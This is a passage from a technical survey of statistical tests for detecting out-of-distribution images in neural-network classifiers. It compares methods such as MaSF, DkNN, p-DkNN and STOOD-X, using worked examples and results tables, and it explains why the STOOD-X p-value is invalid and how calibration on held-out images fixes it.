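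The final step makes the test valid. The first four steps may use training images because, once the training set is fixed, they define a fixed function from images to numbers. Held-out images of class c and a new image of class c are exchangeable, so the new image's T is equally likely to have any rank, however strongly the layers are correlated.

### The two null hypotheses

Haroush and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about an image. The any-class hypothesis is that the image comes from one of the training classes. The predicted-class hypothesis is that it comes from the class the network assigned to it. If the predicted-class hypothesis is false, the image is either OOD or misclassified.

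To test the any-class hypothesis, the user computes q^c for every class and flags the image if the largest of these p-values is at or below α. Their first proposition is that the false-alarm rate is then at most α. This holds because every ID image has a true class, whose p-value is at or below α with probability at most α. The largest p-value cannot be smaller than that one, so it is at or below α no more often.

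The predicted-class hypothesis needs only one p-value, but the network chooses which one by looking at the image under test. The second proposition allows for wrong choices:

false-alarm rate ≤ α × P(the label is right) + P(the label is wrong)

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the test flags every misclassified ID image. With a network accuracy of 95% and a test level of 5%, the bound is 9.75%. A user who wants a bound of at most 5% can lower the level, but only if the network is wrong less than 5% of the time. At an accuracy of 98%, the level has to be about 3.1%.

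The proof also assumes that correctly classified images look no more unusual than ID images of the same class in general, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Without this assumption, the bound is α plus the error rate, or 10% instead of 9.75% in the first example.

### Accuracy and speed of MaSF

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF with the predicted-class hypothesis on 18 combinations of network design and data, using two network designs, three ID datasets and three OOD datasets for each ID dataset. They set every detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. They compared MaSF with detectors including Gram, which checks whether correlations between channels stay within the range seen on training images, and ResFlow, which extends the Mahalanobis detector with a learned model of the features.

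| Detector | Average power | Lowest power | Time per image for its statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% | 11.6 ms |
| Gram | 94.9% | 80.4% | 393.6 ms |
| ResFlow | 89.6% | 48.9% | not measured |
| Mahalanobis | 86.1% | 41.9% | 28.7 ms |
| Softmax baseline | 46.7% | 15.0% | not measured |

The times were measured on a small network that itself takes 12.4 ms per image. Computing the Gram statistic took about 34 times as long as computing MaSF's. The MaSF time excludes looking up p-values, and the Mahalanobis time excludes a computationally intensive preprocessing step that the detector needed to reach the power shown in the table.

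Using many layers made a large difference. The best version of MaSF restricted to a single layer near the end of the network had an average power of 64.7%. Replacing each channel's maximum with its mean lowered the full method's average to 91.1%, and swapping the Simes and Fisher tests lowered it to 90.1%. Haroush and colleagues infer that signs of abnormality spread across layers, whereas within a layer either few channels respond or the channels are strongly correlated. A random tenth of the channels still gave 95.2%, which fits strong correlation better. They chose the best of eight versions with different combining rules using the same 18 comparisons they reported, so MaSF's average is slightly too high, although the runner-up also beat the Gram detector's average.

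These main experiments do not test the guarantee. To match earlier work, Haroush and colleagues estimated all distributions, including the one in the final step, from the network's training images. This breaks exchangeability, so neither proposition applies. They then set the threshold on ID test images to fix the false-alarm rate at 5%.

An appendix describes a proper check for CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers. For each class, the check used 800 held-out images to calibrate the final step and 200 others to examine the p-values, which were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. The average power over 12 comparisons was 98.1%, the same as for those 12 in the main runs. The check left out CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, because it has too few held-out images per class.

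MaSF is weak at detecting near-OOD images. When a network trained on CIFAR-100 received images from CIFAR-10, which has similar but different classes, MaSF caught 5.7% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the softmax baseline caught 17.6%. Early layers respond to edges and textures that both collections share, so most of the p-values in the Fisher sum are noise. For example, a layer with a p-value of 0.1% would be enough to flag an image by itself, but combining it with nine independent layers at 50% gives a Fisher p-value of 16%. Giving the last layer a quarter of the total weight improved detection in some near-OOD comparisons, but average power over four of them was still 23%, against 28% for the softmax baseline.

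### Magesh and colleagues' multiple-testing procedure

MaSF combines one type of statistic across layers. Magesh and colleagues wanted a test that could combine any scores, however they depend on each other, and that came with a guarantee for the user's own calibration set.

Magesh and colleagues also argue for a different null hypothesis. The usual one concerns only the image, although the test is meant to decide whether to trust a particular model's output. Their null hypothesis is that the image and its true label together follow the joint distribution of ID images and the labels the model gives them. It can be false because the image is unfamiliar or because the model has not learned how such images relate to their labels. Nobody knows the true label when the model is in use, so this hypothesis cannot be tested directly. They conclude that a test should use other quantities from inside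 the model, such as the outputs of its layers. In practice, for each of the K scores, they test the simpler hypothesis that it comes from its ID distribution.

The procedure computes a conformal p-value for each score, sorts the p-values, and flags the image if, for any i from 1 to K, the i-th smallest is at or below

α × i / (C × K), where C = (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

If C were 1, this would be the Simes test. The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores. Bates and colleagues' proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not apply here, because it covers p-values of different images, and these p-values all belong to one image. The user chooses ε, and the factor 1 + ε allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance.

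The proof bounds the false-alarm rate by a weighted sum of K² quantities. Each is the realised chance that one score's p-value falls below one of the K limits on an ID image, and each follows a Beta distribution, like the realised false-alarm rates in the previous section. If the calibration set is large enough, all K² quantities stay within a factor 1 + ε of their limits with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The weights then keep the sum, and therefore the false-alarm rate, at or below α.

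The procedure sets strict limits on the p-values. With 11 scores, a level of 10% and ε = 1, C is about 6, and the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.15%, compared with 0.91% in the Simes test. A Bonferroni test with the same allowance for the calibration set has a single limit of 0.45%, so the procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni only when at least four scores are unusual. The stated condition on the calibration set is also demanding, requiring about 10,600 images for these settings and a confidence of 90%.

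#### Results with eleven scores

Magesh and colleagues took their 5,000 calibration images from the networks' training data, so the proof does not strictly cover their experiments, as with MaSF's main runs. The measured false-alarm rates still stayed within the bound in all four settings they checked, and in some cases were well below it.

For one network design they combined five Mahalanobis scores, five Gram scores and the energy score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID collection and a false-alarm rate of 10% for every method, the power on four OOD collections was:

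| Method | Lowest power | Highest power |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73% | 81% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 83% | 91% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92% | 96% |
| All eleven scores combined | 97% | 98% |

Pooling mainly improves the worst case, because scores from different layers detected different OOD collections. The Mahalanobis scores of the second, third and fifth layers helped with scenes and assorted photographs but not with house numbers, for which the fourth layer was more useful. A simple vote, which flags an image when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds, misses images for which only a few do. It caught 81% of the house numbers, compared with 97% for the procedure.

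Results were weaker with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, where combining Mahalanobis and Gram scores on a second network design detected 71% of house-number images, compared with 78% for the Gram detector alone.

### Newer rules for combining scores

Reehorst and Schniter compared several combining rules on 24 scores from networks trained partly to recognise altered versions of the same picture. One of the rules, Stouffer's, converts each p-value to the matching point on a bell curve, called a z-value, and adds the z-values. The sum stays the same when one z-value rises and another falls by the same amount, so the rule cannot detect such a change.

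Their own rule assumes that an OOD image should make every score at least a little more unusual. If a higher z means a more unusual score, each score contributes z²/2 when z is above 0.25 and only 0.25z − 0.03 otherwise. Very unusual scores therefore count heavily, and ordinary ones can cancel little of their effect. The derivation treats the scores as independent, which Reehorst and Schniter do not expect to be true. Dependence between the scores can reduce power, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds if the user calibrates the combined score on held-out ID images.

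With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the new rule had an average AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 96.7% for Fisher and Stouffer, 95.6% for Simes and 95.5% for Bonferroni. The new rule therefore improved very little on Fisher's 1925 test. Simes, which had been the better choice for MaSF's channels, did clearly worse here, probably because these 24 scores tend to respond together.

Using more scores did not always improve detection. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the 24 scores combined detected 54% of CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD for this network. Four of those scores combined by the same rule detected 58%, and the same four combined by the original detector's rule detected 60%.

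*Combine and Conquer* (2024) applies the Fisher and Stouffer methods to scores from existing detectors. It lists other options, such as the smallest p-value or the average, and favours Fisher partly because it is sensitive to the smallest p-value. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) also uses Fisher's method, for single images and for groups as small as two.

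### Testing a group of images

Testing larger groups of images can detect much weaker signals, because evidence from the individual images adds up. For example, a hospital's new scanner may change every image slightly without making any single one look strange. The null hypothesis of a group test is that the new images as a whole come from the ID source.

In simulations, Bates and colleagues found that computing a conformal p-value for each image and combining them with the Fisher test is not valid, especially for large groups. The p-values share one calibration set, and the errors it causes add up over the group. With 1,000 calibration images and a group of 1,000, a Fisher test at a nominal 5% would wrongly flag about 10% of ID groups. The corrected p-values that Bates and colleagues propose avoid this problem.

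#### The kernel two-sample test

A two-sample test compares the new group directly with a group of ID images. The best-known one for data with many dimensions uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and a usual value is the median distance between the images in the two groups. The statistic is then

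MMD² = average similarity within the ID group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the averages within the groups are 0.8 and 0.7 and the average between them is 0.5, MMD² is 0.5. If both groups come from the same source, all three averages should be about equal, so MMD² should be close to zero.

A permutation test turns MMD² into a p-value. It pools the two groups, repeatedly splits the images at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes MMD² for each split. If both groups come from the same source, the original split is no different from a random one. The p-value is the fraction of splits, including the original, whose MMD² is at least as large as the original value. Like the conformal p-value, it requires exchangeability but no assumption about the shape of the data distribution.

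### Sample size and detection in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared MMD with simpler group tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Before testing, they tried several ways of reducing each image to a short list of numbers, including taking the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier and using an autoencoder, a network that here compressed each image into 32 numbers.

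Rabanser and colleagues then ran either one MMD test on the whole list of numbers or a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For instance, if 30% of ID images but 55% of new images have a "cat" probability below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.25. With K numbers per image, they reported a shift if the smallest p-value was below 5% divided by K.

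The shifts included adding noise, rotating and zooming images, altering images to mislead the classifier, and removing some or all images of one class from a group. The shifts varied in strength and in the share of images they affected, and each test was repeated on five random splits of the data.

The separate tests on class probabilities worked best overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the correction for multiple tests is so strict. With 1,000 new images, these tests detected 70% of the shifts. The best MMD version, on numbers from an untrained autoencoder, detected 61%. A user can thus reuse an existing classifier to monitor its own input. Detection depended heavily on the size of the group, as these results for the separate tests on class probabilities show:

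| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Affecting 10% of images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Affecting all images | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

None of these simulated shifts introduces a new class, so most of the altered pictures would not count as OOD under the usual benchmark convention. The table therefore shows how group tests respond to changed cameras or a changed mix of classes, but it gives little evidence of how many images they need to detect an unfamiliar kind of object.

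#### Finding the images behind a shift

Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell ID images from a group of new ones. They trained it on half of each group and measured its accuracy on the other halves. If the groups come from the same source, the accuracy should be about 50%, and a binomial test gives the p-value. When the test detects a shift, the method shows the user, as examples, the images that the classifier assigns most confidently to the new group.

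This test needs many images because it must first train a classifier. It detected 21% of shifts with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues also looked for the images whose removal would most increase the p-values of the other tests, but the results were unremarkable.

The returned images can help the user judge whether a shift is harmful. A person labels them, and the user checks how often the original classifier gets them right. On a collection of photographed objects, the tests correctly detected that the new pictures showed the objects from other angles, but this check indicated that the classifier still worked.

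### A resampling test on unseen bacteria

*Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) applies a permutation test to detector scores. The method computes several scores for each image, such as its distance to the nearest training images and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. It then compares a group of new images with a group from one known class. The test statistic is the average distance between the score lists of images in the same group. If the groups differ, the real split has a lower average than most random splits of the combined images. The p-value is the share of 3,000 random splits with an average at least as low.

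They tested the method on pictures of single bacteria from 21 strains of five species. They trained a classifier on some of the species, then compared groups of 100 images from all five. Most comparisons between strains showed significant differences, except when both groups came from the same species. Results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

The evidence is still thin, because Jayawardana and colleagues show grids of p-values for pairs of groups but give no false-alarm rate or power for the final decision that a group belongs to no known species. That decision requires the group to differ from every known species, much as the any-class test for a single image requires a small p-value for every class. Groups of 100 suit a laboratory that knows all its cells come from one culture, but not one with mixed samples, where a few unfamiliar cells may have little effect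 on the average.

### What a group result implies for a single image

Rabanser and colleagues state that their method cannot decide whether a given image is ID or OOD. A group can fail the test without containing any OOD images. For example, if pictures of one digit become rarer, the group's distribution changes even though each remaining picture is as familiar as before. A group can also pass despite containing OOD images, because a few such images barely affect its distribution. In their experiments, when a shift affected one image in ten, the tests missed it almost half the time even with 1,000 images.

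Some images always rank highest, so the images the method returns may not be out-of-distribution. The method doesn't give them p-values or limit the share that are false alarms. To flag individual images, a user still needs to test each one and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms across the group.

For example, the tests detected a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although its creators supposedly drew both sets from the same source. Many of the most anomalous images were sixes. Training sixes lean slightly to the right, while test sixes are more open and centred, and a separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. The difference is real, but a person would hardly notice it, and it did not hurt the classifier in the check for harm.

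## Tests on distances to the nearest training images

A detector can judge a single image by how close its feature vector is to those of the nearest training images. These tests assume no particular data distribution, but their control of false alarms depends on how they compute a p-value from the neighbours. DkNN (2018) compares each new image with held-out images, and its p-value is valid apart from a tiny error. STOOD-X (2025) uses a standard test whose assumptions do not hold for these distances, so users have to calibrate its p-value before relying on it.

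### The labels of the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, check a classifier's prediction against the labels of similar training images. Their method, DkNN, works on a trained network and needs a labelled calibration set. It has five steps:

1. At every layer, it finds the 75 training images whose outputs are most similar to those of the new image.
2. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours, over all layers together, that have a different label. A high count means that the training images give the label little support.
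3. It computes the same count for every calibration image, using that image's true label.
4. The p-value of a label is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the new image's count for that label.
5. It predicts the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the prediction.

For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are sevens, the count for "7" is 10. If 60 of 750 calibration images have a count of 10 or more, the p-value of "7" is 8%. Every other label has a count of at least 290 and a much lower p-value, so DkNN predicts "7" with a credibility of 8%.

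Flagging an image when its credibility is at or below 5% is a version of the any-class test from the previous section, and the same argument limits its false-alarm rate. The network was trained on neither the calibration images nor the new image, and DkNN compares both with the same training images, so the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images if it is ID. The formula leaves out the 1 that the conformal p-value adds for the new image, which raises the limit on the false-alarm rate only slightly, from 5% to 5.06% with 750 calibration images.

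Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on classifiers for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN. Its predictions were about as accurate as the networks' own, at 99.1% against 99.2% for MNIST and 90.9% against 90.6% for SVHN. On unfamiliar images, its credibility was much lower than the top softmax probability:

| Classifier | Images tested | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
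|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters from computer fonts (NotMNIST) | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

However, the two measures are on different scales. On ID images, the softmax probability was almost always above 80%, whereas credibility varied widely for the house numbers. A user who switched from softmax probability to credibility would therefore need a much lower threshold.

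The average credibility also does not show how many images a test would flag. If every letter had a credibility of 6%, a test at the 5% level would flag none. If 94% of the letters had a credibility of zero and the rest had 100%, the average would still be 6%, but the test would flag 94% of them.

Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, measured detection directly. With thresholds that accepted 95.6% of MNIST digits, DkNN accepted 23.5% of the letters and the softmax baseline accepted 20.0%, so DkNN detected letters less well despite its much lower average credibility. With thresholds that accepted about 90% of the house numbers, DkNN did better, accepting 32% of the CIFAR-10 images against the baseline's 52%.

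Papernot and McDaniel also tested DkNN on images altered to mislead the classifier. One attack on MNIST reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%, but DkNN correctly classified 94.4% of the altered digits because their neighbours in the early layers still came from the right class. A different attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to 16.8%. An attack designed against DkNN changed its prediction for 70% of the house numbers, although many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people.

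DkNN uses distances only to choose the nearest neighbours, so an image far from all the training images can have high credibility if its neighbours share a label. Dziedzic and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on three round clouds of points in a plane. With the thresholds set to accept 96.5% of ID points, DkNN accepted every point from a new cloud ten standard deviations beyond one of the training clouds, and 99.9% of the points from a cloud halfway between two of them.

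### The distance to the k-th neighbour

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance itself as the detector score. The detector takes an image's feature vector from the last layer before the logits, scales it to length 1, and measures the straight-line distance to the scaled feature vector of every training image. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest one, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With k = 1, a single atypical training image could give a nearby out-of-distribution image a low score, so the detector would miss it.

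Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid the assumption behind the Mahalanobis detector, which treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud. They applied a standard test of normality to the feature vectors, and every class failed it at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject even a slight departure from the bell curve, so failing it does not show that the assumption harms detection. The comparison of the two detectors on the same CIFAR-10 network is better evidence:

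| Detector | FPR95 on house numbers | FPR95 on textures | FPR95 on Places365 scenes | Average FPR95 over five OOD collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 9.2% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Distance to the 50th neighbour | 28.0% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five collections but failed badly on the other two, so the nearest-neighbour detector had the better average. The nearest-neighbour detector performed more consistently across collections, which is useful when nobody knows what the OOD images will look like.

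How the network was trained mattered more than the choice of detector. Sun and colleagues retrained it with a contrastive method, which pulls feature vectors of the same class together and pushes other classes away. The nearest-neighbour detector's average FPR95 fell from 29.2% to 11.1%, while a detector that assumes bell-shaped classes reached 16.5% on the retrained network. On ImageNet, however, the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 was about 25 percentage points lower than the other detector's. Near-OOD images remained difficult even after contrastive training. With CIFAR-10 as the ID collection, the nearest-neighbour detector still accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images.

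Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of ID images, typically 95%. They do not compute a p-value, but a user can get one by ranking the new image's distance among the distances of held-out ID images. This is a conformal p-value, because the score is a single number and the training images stay fixed.

A single threshold for all images doesn't account for some classes being more varied than others. A distance that is ordinary for one class may be suspicious for another, so later tests compare distances within the new image's neighbourhood.

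### Abstaining by default in p-DkNN

Dziedzic and colleagues designed p-DkNN to improve on DkNN's p-values. It first finds the new image's nearest neighbours at each layer in a validation set, which the network was not trained on. It then groups the distances to these neighbours by class and tests whether one class is closer than the others:

1. An analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the average distances to all the classes could be equal.
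2. If it rejects this, a t-test for each pair of classes tests whether the new image is closer to one than to the other. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by a measure of their uncertainty.
3. A correction allows for the large number of tests.
4. For each pair of classes, the method averages the p-values over the layers and doubles the result. It then averages and doubles again to get one p-value per class.
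5. If the smallest class p-value is below the chosen level, the method accepts the image and predicts the class that is closest by the largest margin. Otherwise it abstains.
6. It also abstains if the image lies too far outside the convex hull of the predicted class, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the validation images of that class.

Doubling the average p-value gives a valid combined p-value however the layers' p-values depend on each other. For example, p-values of 1%, 1%, 2% and 4% from four layers average 2%, so the combined p-value is 4%. The Fisher test gives a smaller p-value for the same numbers but requires the layers' p-values to be independent.

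p-DkNN is a parametric method because it uses t-tests. These tests assume that the averages behave roughly as they would for normally distributed data, and that the distances are a random sample. The k nearest distances violate the second assumption because the method selects them for being small.

#### What the reversed null hypothesis controls

The usual null hypothesis is that the image is ID, and the test flags the image if the p-value is small. In p-DkNN, the null hypothesis is that no class is clearly closer than the others, and the method accepts the image if the p-value is small. A Type I error is therefore a wrong acceptance instead of a false alarm. Dziedzic and colleagues chose this null hypothesis because they consider a wrong acceptance more dangerous. In their example, calling a malignant tumour benign is worse than calling a benign one malignant.

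This does not guarantee power, because the null hypothesis is that the distances to the classes are equal, and an OOD image may be much closer to one class than to the others. As an earlier section explained, no test can give that guarantee. In the experiment with three clouds, p-DkNN rejected every point of the distant cloud for being too far from the convex hull, and none because of the p-values. The limit on the distance from the hull has no significance level. For the cloud halfway between two others, the p-values accounted for 53% of the rejections and the hull for 47%.

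On real images, p-DkNN accepted between 16% and 41% of OOD images. Dziedzic and colleagues set all three methods to accept about the same share of ID images, which was 95.6% for MNIST and roughly 90% for the other collections. The share of OOD images that each method accepted was:

| ID collection | OOD collection | Softmax baseline | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Letters | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
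| MNIST digits | Clothing | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Letters | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | MNIST digits | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN house numbers | Traffic signs | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | SVHN house numbers | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

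The new method did better than DkNN in six of the eight comparisons and was never the worst of the three methods. But the softmax baseline, which uses no neighbours, was the best in three of the comparisons. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, with neighbours from the training set and without the hull check, p-DkNN did slightly worse than DkNN.

A strict version of p-DkNN rejected 10% of ID images on MNIST, even though the classifier is about 99% accurate on that task. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore relaxed the method and gave the deeper layers more weight.

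They also describe DkNN's uncertainty estimates as not statistically well-founded. However, DkNN has the stronger guarantee on false alarms, because it computes its p-value by comparison with held-out images and does not assume a particular distribution of distances. In p-DkNN, the significance level the user chooses does not limit the share of ID images that the method rejects.

### The detection test in STOOD-X

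Luengo and Herrera return to the usual null hypothesis and replace the t-test with a test on ranks. STOOD-X assumes that an ID image lies about as far from its neighbours as those neighbours lie from theirs, and that an OOD image lies farther away. The detection stage works as follows:

1. The network computes the new image's feature vector and predicts a class. The user can keep only a share of the features, starting with the most important.
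2. The method finds the K nearest training images of the predicted class and records their distances from the new image. The default K is 500.
3. For each of these neighbours, it finds the neighbour's own K nearest training images, leaving out the neighbour itself, and records those distances too.
4. A one-sided Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test compares the two sets of distances. Its p-value is small if the new image's distances tend to be larger.
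5. The method flags the image if the p-value is below the chosen level.

The distance is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance. Given the same features, STOOD-X and the detector by Sun and colleagues therefore rank neighbours in the same order, but they use the distances differently.

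Luengo and Herrera considered comparing the new image with the whole training set or with every class in turn. They chose to compare it only with the predicted class because an image that the network labels "fox" may lie among the training images of another class, and the broader comparisons would then hide the mistake. STOOD-X therefore tests a hypothesis close to the predicted-class hypothesis of Haroush and colleagues. It can also flag ID images that the network has misclassified or that lie near the boundary between two classes.

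#### A worked case

In an invented example, an image has three neighbours at distances of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.47. With K = 3, the neighbours would have nine distances of their own, but six are enough to show the calculation: 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.44.

The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic U is the number of pairs in which the new image's distance is larger. There are 3 × 6 = 18 pairs. The distance 0.42 is larger than five of the neighbours' distances, and 0.45 and 0.47 are each larger than all six, so U is 5 + 6 + 6 = 17.

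Under the null hypothesis, the new image's three distances are equally likely to be any three of the nine, which gives 84 possible arrangements. Only one arrangement gives U = 18, where the new image has the three largest distances, and only one gives U = 17, the observed value. The p-value is therefore 2/84, or 2.4%, so a test at the 5% level flags the image.

For large K, software approximates the full count using a normal distribution. This distribution describes only how U varies when all arrangements are equally likely, so the approximation assumes nothing about how the distances are distributed.

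### The number of neighbours and the share of features

Luengo and Herrera varied K on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used the code of the OpenOOD benchmark, which counts OOD images as positive. The fourth column below is therefore the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of near-OOD images:

| K | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | False alarms when catching 95% of near-OOD images | Computing time |
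|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72.3% | 74.8% | 100% | 4 s |
| 36 | 76.5% | 80.8% | 74.9% | 5 s |
| 144 | 80.2% | 88.4% | 67.3% | 10 s |
| 500 | 81.7% | 91.2% | 62.0% | 30 s |
| 5,000 | 81.9% | 92.2% | 62.1% | 269 s |

Using more neighbours improved detection, especially for far-OOD images, but using 5,000 instead of 500 took nine times as long and added at most one percentage point. Luengo and Herrera therefore chose 500. With 500 neighbours, catching 95% of near-OOD images still means flagging 62% of the ID images.

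The preprint describes a search for neighbours within the predicted class, but its largest setting uses 5,000 neighbours, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. The preprint does not explain how neighbours were selected for that setting.

The effect of dropping features depended on the dataset. The results for near-OOD images were:

| ID collection and network | All features | 50% of features | 25% of features | 12.5% of features |
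|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.6% |

On the two small collections, AUROC fell steadily as features were removed. On ImageNet it barely changed, and the transformer scored 0.2 percentage points higher with a quarter of its features than with all of them. Luengo and Herrera suggest that the less important features add noise, but such a small gain is weak evidence for that. The table does show that most features are unnecessary for detection on ImageNet, which is useful for explanation because a person has fewer features to inspect.

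Luengo and Herrera chose the share of features that gave the highest near-OOD AUROC on each dataset and reported their main results on the same OOD collections. The differences are small, so this could have inflated the results only slightly. For the transformer, however, the main results are 81.9% and 92.2%, higher than any of the listed results with 500 neighbours and almost the same as those with 5,000.

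### Why the STOOD-X p-value is not valid

A valid p-value is at or below 5% for at most 5% of ID images. Luengo and Herrera argue that if the new image and its neighbours come from the same source, their distances do too, so the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test can compare them. But the test also requires the distances to be exchangeable, meaning that every arrangement of them is equally likely. The distances don't meet this requirement, for several reasons.

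#### Distances from the same image

All K distances in the first group are measured from the new image, so they are all large if that image happens to lie in a sparse part of its class. The test treats them as K separate pieces of evidence, although they mostly reflect where that one image lies.

In an extreme case, every image has its own typical distance to its neighbours, and its distances hardly vary around that value. If K = 3 and the new image is ID and no different in kind from its three neighbours, it has a 25% chance of having the largest typical distance of the four. When it does, all three of its distances are larger than all nine of the neighbours' distances. Only one of the 220 possible arrangements is that extreme, so the p-value is 1/220, or about 0.5%. A test at the 5% level would therefore flag at least a quarter of the ID images.

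Real distances vary more than this, so the error will usually be smaller for such a low K. But ID images differ in their distance from their neighbours, and any such difference counts as evidence against the null hypothesis in the test.

#### A p-value that depends on K

In the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, more data makes a small difference more significant. This is reasonable when the data come from separate subjects, but in STOOD-X the user can produce more distances from the same image by raising K.

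Suppose that the new image's distance is the larger one in 55% of all pairs, whatever K is. With K distances for the new image and K² for its neighbours, the bell-curve approximation gives these p-values:

| K | p-value | Share of pairs needed for a p-value of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31% | 66.8% |
| 36 | 15% | 58.0% |
| 144 | 1.9% | 54.0% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 52.1% |

At the default of 500, the test flags an image if its distances are larger in more than 52.1% of pairs, a threshold many ordinary images will exceed. The p-values are close to 0 for images in slightly sparse regions and close to 1 for images in slightly crowded ones. The p-values of ID images should therefore cluster near 0 and 1, whereas a valid test would spread them roughly evenly.

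#### Stored images and new images

The network was trained on the stored images but not on the new one. Training pulls the feature vectors of each class together, so training images tend to be closer to one another than a new ID image is to them. The new image's larger distances add false alarms. Dziedzic and colleagues avoid this problem by taking p-DkNN's neighbours from a validation set.

The method selects the neighbours for being close to the new image, so they are also not a random sample of ID images. If the new image is at the edge of its class, most of its neighbours lie further in, where images are closer together. The neighbours' distances to their own nearest training images are therefore smaller, which makes the new image look more unusual than it is.

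#### What the preprint reports

Luengo and Herrera interpret the p-value as the likelihood that an image is ID, but even a valid p-value does not measure that. For example, they describe an OOD picture with a p-value of 2% as having an ID membership score of 2%.

The STOOD-X paper does not report how many ID images the method flags at a level such as 5%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the benchmark's FPR95 uses a threshold chosen to catch 95% of the OOD images, so neither measure would reveal an invalid p-value. The size of the error is therefore unknown, but measuring it would only require computing p-values for held-out ID images and counting how many are at or below 5%.

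The journal version of *STOOD-X* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2026) has a slightly different title from the preprint and an almost identical abstract. The abstract describes the same two stages and the same Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, and it does not mention calibration or a measured false-alarm rate.

### Calibrating the test on held-out images

The invalid p-value does not undermine the AUROC results. All images have the same K, so a larger U always means a smaller p-value, and both put the images in the same order. STOOD-X can therefore be a good detector even though its p-value is wrong. The remedy is to treat the p-value as a detector score and to calibrate it:

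1. Set aside ID images that the network was not trained on and that played no part in choosing K or the share of features.
2. Run the STOOD-X test on each of them, using the same stored training images.
3. Run it on the new image and compute its conformal p-value, counting the held-out images whose STOOD-X p-value is at least as small.

For example, suppose the new image has a STOOD-X p-value of 0.005% and 120 of 999 held-out images have one at least as small. The conformal p-value is then 121/1,000, or 12.1%. The original test flags the image at any common significance level, but the calibrated test does not flag it at 5%.

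Calibration deals with all of the problems above. As with MaSF, the procedure is a fixed rule that turns an image into a number, so the dependence between the distances doesn't matter. The network was trained on neither the held-out images nor the new one, so the comparison is fair. Raising K can still change how well the test separates ID from OOD images, but it no longer affects the limit on false alarms.

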